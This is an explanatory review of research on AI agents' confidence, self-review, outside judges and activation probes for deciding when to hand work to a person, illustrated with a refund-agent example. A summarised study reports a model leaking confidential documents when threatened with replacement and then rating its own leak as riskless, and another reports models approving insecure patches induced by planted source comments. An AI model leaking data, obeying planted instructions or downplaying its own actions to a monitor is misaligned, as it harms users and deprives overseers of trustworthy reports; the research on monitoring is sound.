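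The Sonnet models' rising confidence seems to contradict the "cold feet" that Kaddour and colleagues observed in Claude Opus 4.5, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the model doing the work to estimate its chances of success, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the work so far. In both studies, estimates made during the work did not reliably predict whether it would succeed.

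### Does the pattern hold for models released in 2026?

Most newer models are still overconfident. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then asked them to score their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their self-assigned scores had little relation to their results. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several programs that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

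Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, but it passed 96.8% of the tests, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. When it did badly, it was overconfident too. On one large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted scores of about 70% but actually scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively. These runs are preliminary and did not include the newest models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

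Smaller models tend to be worse at predicting their own failures. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, was overconfident by 13 and 15 points on two sets of tasks. The other two models have about 9 billion parameters each. Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rate fell. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts. This is a problem for systems that use a small model and escalate to a larger one, because the small model has to recognise when it needs help.

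The evidence on ranking is more encouraging. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models for their confidence after they had finished.

| Model | AUROC on AppWorld | AUROC on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.58 | 0.76 |

AppWorld consists of everyday tasks across simulated apps. Most of these values are far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. Better models may partly explain this, but the tests also differ. SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, and in this study the models wrote each repair in a single call instead of working through many steps. Even among the newer models, the AUROC on AppWorld ranges from 0.58 to 0.83, so an operator can't assume a score that works for one model will work for another.

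Accuracy also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five open-weight models through long web-research tasks. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60. The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, so early confidence refers to a plan that the agent later drops. They found that restarting after low final confidence worked better than intervening midway. Restarting helps when the agent has only produced an answer that people can discard, but not when it has already sent a payment.

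### Adding information that the score lacks

Training can sometimes teach a model to predict its own failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an older 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, to state at each step its chance of finishing the task, and rewarded it for accuracy against the eventual outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the model's AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Some of that reflected position in the run, since a predictor given only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81, while the untrained model's was near chance.

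The gains were smaller in live runs and came mostly from recognising hard tasks. Predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail was harder. An agent that could only recognise hard tasks could route difficult refunds to the clerk at the start, but would be little help in checking a decision it had already made.

Zhang and colleagues used a model's past results to adjust its confidence, without changing the model itself. Their system stores past tasks with the model's stated confidence and the graded outcome. For a new task, it finds the 50 cases most similar in both task and confidence and calculates their success rate. It also shows the model some of these cases, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the success rate. Platt scaling gives every 0.90 the same corrected value, but this method can give a 0.90 on an electronics refund a different value from a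 0.90 on clothing, so it can improve how well the scores rank tasks by likelihood of success. On AppWorld, the average AUROC across four models rose from 0.72 to 0.86.

The outcomes must come from a source other than the model. Grades from a separate judge that agreed with the true outcomes 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded its own past work, the record did worse than one without outcomes, because the model mislabelled the cases where it had been confident and wrong.

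## Does a model miss the same errors when it checks itself?

An agent that reviews each decision before acting on it may approve its own confident mistakes, as a model did when it graded its own past work in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 requests and gets 100 of them wrong. A checker reviews every decision and passes the doubtful ones to the clerk. If the checker catches 80% of the errors, 20 remain. Those cost the shop 20 × 40 = 800, and the clerk's reviews of the other 80 cost 80 × 5 = 400. Suppose instead that the agent checks itself, and that it catches 80% of other people's errors but only 40% of its own. Then 60 errors remain. Leaving aside any correct decisions sent to the clerk, the total cost rises from 1,200 to 2,600. An operator who had tested the agent on clerks' old mistakes would have expected only 20 errors to remain.

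An agent can miss its own error on review for different reasons. It may lack a fact. If the shop has cut its return window from 30 days to 14 and nobody has updated the agent's instructions, the agent will approve a return on day 20 and approve it again on review. It may also have misread the request. If a customer who bought a lamp and a kettle asks to return "the black one", meaning the kettle, and the agent thinks they mean the lamp, checking whether the lamp qualifies for a refund won't reveal the mistake. Or the agent may have enough information to spot the mistake but rate the decision too favourably because it has already made that decision.

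A review in a separate conversation should remove the attachment to an earlier answer. It can also catch a misreading if the reviewer works from the customer's own words rather than the agent's summary. It won't reveal the new return window unless the reviewer has the new policy.

### Rating the same action as one's own

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured the attachment by changing where an action appeared in the conversation. It tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on coding and computer-use tasks. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for the rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same response.

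In one coding test, the models wrote patches for real software issues that an older 70-billion-parameter model had failed to solve, then rated the patches for correctness. Each project's own tests determined which patches worked. Ratings made in a fresh conversation separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response.

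The AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, and a higher cutoff cannot undo that.

In a security test, the researchers planted comments in the source files that looked like maintainers' notes but encouraged insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

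The computer-use tests included 200 prewritten scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. They also included a simulation in which an email assistant threatened with replacement could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. The opposite shift, toward a higher risk rating for its own action, was five to ten times less common.

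Telling a model that it wrote the action had little effect on its ratings. In fresh conversations, the average rating typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 between prompts that named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The position of the action in the conversation mattered much more. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for hidden reasoning produced no consistent improvement.

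Developers could miss the problem because they often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples. When a different model had written the patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the two versions that presented them as the rater's own work. A developer who chose a cutoff from that result would let through more failing patches than expected once the model started rating its own. Results on fixed examples varied by task, however. In the prewritten computer-use scenarios, models did underrate the risk of actions they had not generated. On a set of prewritten essays, only three of the ten models were more lenient on average when the essay was presented as their own.

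The AUROC of 0.99 isn't a reliable guide to how well fresh reviews work in general, because the separate agents that judged finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues did little better than chance on harder tasks. A new conversation removes one source of error but doesn't give the model the ability to tell good patches from bad ones. Khullar and colleagues also describe their datasets and prompts as simple, and they did not test long runs with many turns.

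They advise developers to copy the transcript and the proposed action into a new context for review. Asking the agent a follow-up question is simpler and takes less computation, since the system can reuse the work it has already done on the conversation.

### Correcting an answer already given

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar gap when models had the chance to correct a mistake. He placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with errors from real model solutions. He defines the blind spot as

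1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply) / (success rate when it is in the user's message).

The refund agent catches 80% of other people's errors and 40% of its own, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 50%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models where the test was possible, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

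These models corrected the same errors when they came from the user, so they had the ability to fix them. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty reply cut the blind spot by 89.3% without training. One 14-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without the word and 86.8% with it. Models that reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets he examined, at least three quarters of the examples contained no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such phrases in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

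This seems to conflict with the finding that a larger reasoning budget did not reduce self-attribution bias, but the tests differ. In the correction test, a model could keep working on its answer, while Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate a finished action. Reasoning may help a model recover from a mistake while it is still working without making it rate its finished actions more strictly.

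Every item in the correction benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises earlier work in which self-correction sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

Tsui warns that the 64.5% comes from inserted errors and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. He also collected errors in maths and factual questions that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. If the refund agent's errors were similar, a fresh check would catch only 4 to 11 of the 100 wrong decisions. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, although the test can't establish that.

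Better information should help a model find errors that it misses on a second look. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes* (2024) concludes that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available. That feedback could be the order record or current return policy for a refund, or test results for a patch.

### Errors that different models share

A different model has different weights and perhaps different knowledge, but as a judge it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks if the two learned from similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers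 at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

This evidence suggests that choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 points more often than other pairs. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added about 5. An operator who wants a strong judge for a strong agent may therefore get one that shares many of the agent's errors, whichever company made it. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public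 link between the two models.

A vote among many models can also fail because the models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, though, at least one model was right. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 voters were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

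These tests count how often models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A refund decision has only two outcomes, so two wrong models always give the same answer, and the useful measure is how often the judge errs on the same requests as the agent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of requests. If the actual figure were 91%, their agreement would be halfway from chance to perfect, since (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

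With this much overlap, the judge misses 55 of the agent's 100 wrong decisions on the 1,000 requests. It objects to the other 45 and to 45 right ones, so the total cost is 55 × 40 + 90 × 5 = 2,650. If its errors were independent of the agent's, it would miss 10 wrong decisions and object to the other 90 and to 90 right ones, for a total of 10 × 40 + 180 × 5 = 1,300. Both judges are right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

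Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure of overlap to questions with several options and to the probabilities that models assign to them. Nine judge models graded free-text answers from 39 models without access to the right answers. Judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

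Kim and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as right. An outside judge from the agent's own family may therefore miss the same errors as the agent, which is a concern for products that use a classifier from that family to approve the agent's actions. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the mistakes of current models may overlap more or less than they found.

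### Does separating the two jobs help?

The clearest comparison is in *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), which tested coding agents on software tasks whose instructions left out crucial context that the agents could ask for. In one set-up, a single agent both wrote the code and decided when to ask. In the other, the main agent edited the code while a second agent followed the work and looked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks and the two-agent set-up solved 69.4%.

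*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, gives more figures from a later revision of the paper.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent codes and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| A second agent looks for missing information | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete instructions from the start | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Claude solved 54.8% of the tasks when it could not ask questions. In the separated set-up, it asked on 68.8% of the tasks. On the rest, it solved 76.9%, compared with 77.6% when it could not ask, so the missing details made little difference there. If the 76.9% and 77.6% figures cover the same tasks, its success rate on the tasks where it did ask rose from about 44% to 66%.

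Timing may explain part of the gain. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the work, when it had already committed to an approach, while the separated set-up asked 41.8% early and 43.4% in the middle. Claude and Kimi had the same overall success rate, but Claude asked about 210 questions per 100 tasks and Kimi at least 750, all of which a person would have to answer.

Both agents ran on the same model, so the improvement came from dividing the work and not from new knowledge. That fits the idea that a model can detect a gap in the instructions more easily when it isn't also writing the code. But the second agent also adds computation and its own instructions, and the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The study measured whether agents detected missing information before finishing, which is different from catching a wrong decision that looks complete.

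*Cross-Context Review* recommends reviewing finished work in a separate session, on the hypothesis that a model will then treat its own output as someone else's. It did not measure the blind spot directly, but Khullar and colleagues' fresh-context results support the hypothesis, at least on short tasks.

### What an outside judge may lack

The main argument for letting the acting model judge itself is that it has more information about its own work. Its context includes the files, the customer's messages and what each tool returned. It might also have internal signals about whether it is right that never appear in its output. An outside judge that receives only the proposed refund has neither that context nor those signals.

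The evidence that models have private knowledge of their own correctness is weak. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct, given the question and the answer. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, so the judge's strength mattered more than whether it was judging itself. When the two were about equally good predictors, neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

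*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. If two models tend to fail on the same questions, the outside model can predict the other's failures well from its own difficulty, without any insight into the other model. The paper therefore also looked at questions where the models disagreed, comparing classifiers trained on a model's own activations with classifiers trained on another model's. In mathematical reasoning, the model's own activations still gave no advantage.

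These experiments use single questions that both models can see in full, so they don't test the argument about context. An agent halfway through a long task has information that is absent from the final action. An operator can pass the transcript to the judge, but has to pay for the judge to read it. If the transcript includes the agent's summary of the request, the judge may also repeat the agent's misreading.

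A judge without the context will mostly make a different kind of error, which is objecting to right decisions that it cannot confirm. Suppose the refund agent's self-check catches 40 of the 100 wrong decisions and objects to 5% of the 900 right ones. If each missed error costs 40 and each objection costs 5, the total is 60 × 40 + 85 × 5 = 2,825. An outside judge that catches 80 wrong decisions costs less as long as it objects to fewer than about 36% of the right ones. If it shares so many of the agent's errors that it catches only 45, that limit falls to about 9%.

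## Can a model's internal activations show when it should defer?

A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's activations for signs of trouble that don't appear in its output. Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of them, often several thousand long, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe uses some of these numbers to estimate the chance that the model will fail.

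### How to build a probe

The shop can build a probe for its refund agent only if it has access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out models over the internet usually don't provide. The steps are:

1. Run the agent on several thousand past requests and save its decisions.
2. Mark each decision right or wrong.
3. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token for each request. The last token of the request gives an estimate before the agent decides, and the last token of its decision gives one afterwards.
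4. Fit a logistic regression, which learns one weight per activation and a constant, to predict which decisions were wrong.
5. Choose a cutoff on requests that the fit did not use.

For a new request, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and the constant to get z, and converts z into a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose there are only three activations, 0.4, −1.0 and 1.5, with weights 1.0, −0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −3.0. Then z is 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.2 − 3.0 = −0.9, and the risk is 0.29. The shop's cutoff is a 0.875 chance of being right, or a risk of 0.125, so this request goes to the clerk. This assumes the probe is calibrated. If it isn't, the shop can recalibrate it or use a certified threshold.

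In this mixed design, the signal comes from inside the acting model and the operator sets the cutoff. Training the model against its probe could distort the signal.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements. Semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, use activations from a single run to estimate semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree in meaning. Training the probes doesn't require correct answers, but like semantic entropy itself, they miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

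### A speech model that hands over hard questions

In *Local or Escalate?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to MiniCPM-o 4.5, a speech model with 9 billion parameters, without changing the model. When the model is about to speak, the probe uses its activations to estimate the risk that its answer will be wrong. If the risk is low, the model answers at once. If it is high, the model says that it needs to double-check, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5 with web search, supplies an answer for it to speak. The probe typically takes 45 milliseconds on a spoken question because the model has already computed the activations.

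The researchers fitted the probe on 5,228 examples, using GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether the speech model's answers were right. They then set three cutoffs, meant to send 15%, 30% and 50% of questions to the expert, and tested them on 240 other questions.

| Rule | Sent to the expert | Accuracy | Accuracy if the same share were random | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 42.1% | – | 1.08 s |
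| Probe, 15% cutoff | 8.3% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 2.15 s |
| Probe, 30% cutoff | 28.3% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 4.67 s |
| Probe, 50% cutoff | 50.0% | 69.2% | 60.8% | 5.95 s |
| Always ask | 100% | 79.6% | – | 8.68 s |

At the 50% cutoff, accuracy rose by 27 points, but sending a random half of the questions to the expert would have raised it by about 19. The probe's choice of questions therefore accounts for roughly 8 of those 27 points.

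The gains were mostly on factual questions. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 92.5% on 40 factual questions, but only from 65.0% to 66.7% on 60 maths questions, although the expert alone scored 80.0% on the maths. The probe was good at detecting confident wrong answers (AUROC 0.81) but no better than chance at detecting errors in multi-step reasoning (0.47). One plausible reason is that the probe reads the activations before the model has made the error. Waiting for two more pieces of the answer raised the average AUROC on outside question sets from 0.755 to 0.791, but by then the model has already started answering.

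The expert could fix five of the maths failures, and the probe gave these five higher risk scores than most of the problems that the model solved. All five still fell below the cutoff of 0.55, which He and colleagues had set for all English questions together. A separate, lower cutoff for maths might have caught them.

Like a confidence threshold, the probe predicts whether the speech model will fail, not whether the expert will do better. A similar probe in the earlier refund example would therefore also defer on the unreadable receipts.

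### Which layer and which token

A probe's performance depends greatly on which layer it reads. For typed questions, He and colleagues trained probes on every kind of question except maths and tested them on maths. The AUROC was 0.931 at layer 22 of 36 but 0.366 at the last layer, so the last-layer probe usually ranked failures as safer than successes. Averaging the activations over all the tokens, instead of using only the last token, reduced the drop in the late layers.

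The last layer sometimes worked well, with an AUROC of 0.936 when the researchers trained and tested on spoken questions. The best layer therefore depends on the model and the form of the input, and a developer has to find it by testing. The probe in the finished system uses layer 22 and combines the latest activations with two averages, one over the most recent tokens and one over the input.

Probes can also carry over from typed to spoken questions, which is useful because typed questions are cheaper to collect and label. The researchers presented 600 questions in both forms, trained probes on the typed versions and tested them on the spoken ones. The probe on layer 22 had an AUROC of 0.855, while probes on the earliest layers had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60. On 200 recordings of people asking new questions, the layer 22 probe had an AUROC of 0.760.

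### HARISSA

The speech system makes its estimate as the answer begins. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also checks the finished answer. It is designed for organisations such as hospitals that may not want to send data to an outside model, so it can only pass a hard question to a person.

On a single device, a 4-billion-parameter model can answer directly or reason at length first, which takes about eight times as long. One probe estimates whether an attempt is worthwhile before the model answers, and another estimates afterwards whether the answer is right. If the direct answer looks wrong, the model tries again with reasoning, and if that answer also looks wrong, the question goes to a person.

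The estimate made after the answer was much better than the one made before it, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.63 on medical exam questions. When the researchers tuned the cutoffs on a device, the best setting did not use the estimate made before the answer on any of the three benchmarks.

To compare deferral signals, they scored the same answers in several ways and deferred the lowest-scoring 10%. Their baselines included sequence likelihood, the probability that the model gives to its own answer text, and Self-REF, which trains a model to add a confidence token after its answer. The comparison on BBH, a set of general reasoning problems, comes to this for every 1,000 questions:

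| Signal used to defer 100 questions | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11 | 102 |
| Self-REF confidence | 34 | 79 |
| Sequence likelihood | 37 | 76 |
| HARISSA's answer probe | 64 | 49 |

The probe was the best signal in five of six combinations of benchmark and hardware. The exception was MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, on a server with four sizes of model. There, the share of wrong answers was about one percentage point higher with the probe than with sequence likelihood. Self-REF was also at a disadvantage because its model scored answers written by a different fine-tuned model.

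The cutoff mattered here too. Alkiek and colleagues decided when to defer with the same cutoff they used to decide when to try a more resource-intensive way of answering. On the server, this led to no deferrals on MedMCQA, and users would have received wrong answers to 39.8% of the questions. On the device, it led to deferral on 23.7% of the questions and cut wrong answers from 31.5% to 17.4%.

HARISSA fine-tunes the model to make its activations predict its own correctness, rather than probing an unchanged model. This raised the answer probe's AUROC by 0.06 to 0.12 on the device and changed the model's accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Without the fine-tuning, the whole system was 2.5 to 5.5 points less accurate on the device. An operator who copies the method has to retrain the acting model, and so loses one of the main advantages of adding a rule afterwards.

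### Do activations contain more than the output?

A probe is worth the extra work only if it outperforms signals that are easier to get from the model's output. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found more information about accuracy in the activations just after an answer than in the model's stated confidence. But stated confidence is a weak baseline, weaker than the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words.

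Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed. It answered "yes" every time, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but most of that information was also in its output probabilities. The model tended to give "yes" a larger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid, and the size of that lead had an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cutoff on the lead raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008.

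The probabilities were much less useful in the speech study. Just before the model spoke, the uncertainty in its next word had an average AUROC of 0.545 on the outside English questions, compared with 0.775 for the probe. This is probably because the next word in the logic test was the verdict itself, whereas a spoken answer may begin with "The" whether it is right or wrong. A refund agent that ends with a single word, "refund" or "refuse", is closer to the logic test, so its operator should try the word probabilities before building a probe.

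Villuri and colleagues also tested models that wrote out their own conclusions. In a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than activations did, with an AUROC of 0.947 compared with 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. Without a comparison to such features, a probe can seem useful when it is only detecting these obvious failures.

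### Can an outside model recover the same information?

*Masked by Consensus* compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's. The model's own activations gave no reliable advantage on complete test sets and none in maths, but they gave a small advantage on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, they raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers, for all four models tested.

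The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. The researchers suggest that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact, which another model can't predict from the question. The difficulty of a maths problem seems to depend on the problem itself. These probes used only the question, before the model gave any answer. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the study did not cover coding or tasks with long contexts.

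The speech study supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to judge from the text of each question whether a small voice assistant would get it wrong. On questions about obscure people and things, its AUROC was 0.701, compared with 0.863 for the probe. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the two performed equally well. However, the probe had thousands of records of the voice assistant's failures and GPT-5.4 mini had none, so some of the difference may come from those records rather than from private information.

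An outside judge can also learn from such a record. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the graded answers of eight others. Given only the text, it predicted whether Llama3.1-8B was right with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.807 for Llama's own P(True). In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), at least one outside classifier beat the model's own yes-or-no assessment in all but one configuration. Both results compare outside judges with a model's reports about itself, so they don't rule out a further signal in its activations.

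An operator who rents a model can also run a smaller open model over its output and probe the smaller model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used this method to detect unsupported statements, with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. An observer model with 3 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones. For the refund agent, this method would let its operator check the agent's stated reasons against the order record without access to the agent's internals.

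So the privileged information in a model's own activations seems to be small and limited to what the model remembers. A stronger practical reason to use activations is that they are available before the model finishes its answer and require almost no extra computation. In the speech system, calling GPT-5.4 mini instead of using activations added a 0.64-second delay to the questions that the acting model answered itself.

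### When the probe follows the model's own opinion

A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong could succeed by detecting the model's confidence, because a model is usually confident in its right answers and less confident in some of its wrong ones. Such a probe would fail where the model's confidence doesn't match whether the answer is right.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is right from whether the model judges it to be right. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether each answer was right. Lu built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations on right and wrong answers, and tested it on right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had endorsed.

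When Lu built the probe on one subject and tested it on the other, it scored wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected in all eight comparisons. The AUROC for this reversed ranking ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu recorded the activations before the model was asked for its judgement, so the probe was not simply detecting the model's "yes" or "no".

When the refund agent approves a late return because nobody told it about the new return window, its activations may closely resemble those behind a correct approval. The probe would then miss the error, as a self-check does.

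Lu selected cases where the model was confident but wrong, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The results are also based on simple averages, and a classifier trained on the target task might do better.

### New domains, labels and updates

Many probes do worse on questions unlike their training data. Alkiek and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes transferred poorly between datasets, and they fitted their own probes separately for each benchmark. The speech probe transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.848 on questions like those in its training data and an average of 0.783 on four outside datasets.

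Its cutoffs transferred less well than its ranking. The cutoff meant to send half of all questions to the expert sent 21.2% on one outside set and 62.5% on another. The 15% cutoff sent between 0% and 7.5%. An operator who plans for a fixed number of reviews a day therefore has to watch the actual rate and adjust. Calibration can fail in the same way. *Grounding Probes* reports usable probabilities when about 35% of answers contained unsupported statements, but much worse decisions at the standard cutoff of 0.5 for two models with a rate near 10%.

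The labels are often the largest expense. If the refund agent is wrong on 10% of requests, 5,000 labelled requests contain about 500 failures to learn from. At 5 per review, the labels cost 25,000, as much as 625 wrong refunds. Cheap labels can be misleading. Villuri and colleagues first marked answers as correct if they shared enough keywords with the right one, and 15.7% passed. More careful grading by two strong models reduced that to 5.5%. The keyword labels partly measured the form of the text, so the probes appeared to detect correctness when they were detecting form, and this false signal persisted on new kinds of problem.

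A probe's weights are also fitted to one version of one model. The speech model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B. For typed questions, a probe on the last layer of Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.958. After the extra training, a newly fitted probe on the same layer had an AUROC of 0.366, although a probe on layer 22 still worked. So after an update the operator may have to refit the probe and choose a new layer. When He and colleagues applied their method to a second speech model, they refitted the probe and used three different layers.

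An outside judge that uses only text may need less work when the acting model is updated. The judge in *Generalized Correctness Models* was not trained on answers from Qwen3-32B, but its confidence in them was better calibrated than Qwen3-32B's own, with an average calibration error of 0.029 compared with 0.073. It transferred less well to new kinds of question, where the researchers recalibrated it with 5% of the new data.

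## What changes when an agent acts over many steps?

Chow's rule treats each decision as separate. The agent decides a request, the clerk may check it, and the next request is unaffected. But an agent that repairs a program or settles a long dispute takes dozens of steps towards one result, and each step affects what it faces next.

### Small errors over 50 steps

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, so it fails almost two tasks in three. It would need an error rate of about 0.2% per step to succeed nine times out of ten.

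Under Chow's rule with the shop's cutoff of 0.875, the agent would never ask for help, because every step is 98% likely to be right. Reviewing all 50 steps at 5 each would be a waste, because it would cost 250 to prevent an average loss of about 25 (0.636 × 40). But a single review of the finished work would cost 5 and could prevent the whole loss, if the clerk could check all 50 steps for that price and still undo any mistake.

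The 36% figure assumes that the errors are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example in which each step succeeds half the time. If both steps succeed only when the same coin toss lands heads, half of all tasks succeed. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails on that toss, no task succeeds. Multiplying the two success rates gives 25% in both cases.

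When an agent's errors cluster in a few tasks, more tasks succeed than multiplying the per-step success rates would suggest. If all the errors fall in a fifth of tasks, where the agent gets 10% of steps wrong, its overall error rate is still 2%, but about 80% of its tasks succeed. Lin and colleagues found such clustering in both models they tested in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the per-step rates underestimated how often runs were error-free. Agents can also recover from some wrong steps by trying again, and still complete the task.

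### When a handover comes too late

Steps also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still differ in how much a handover would help, so Lin and colleagues judge a handover by its *intervention advantage*, a measure from earlier work. This is the expected result if someone steps in now minus the expected result if the agent carries on.

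Suppose the refund agent settles disputed orders, and 80% of them end well when it works alone. The clerk can take over at any of three points, but can repair less of the damage at each later point.

| When the clerk takes over | Cases that end well | Average cost of mistakes | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent replies | 96% | 1.6 | 5 | 6.6 |
| After it has promised an outcome | 94% | 2.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
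| After it has paid | 84% | 6.4 | 5 | 11.4 |
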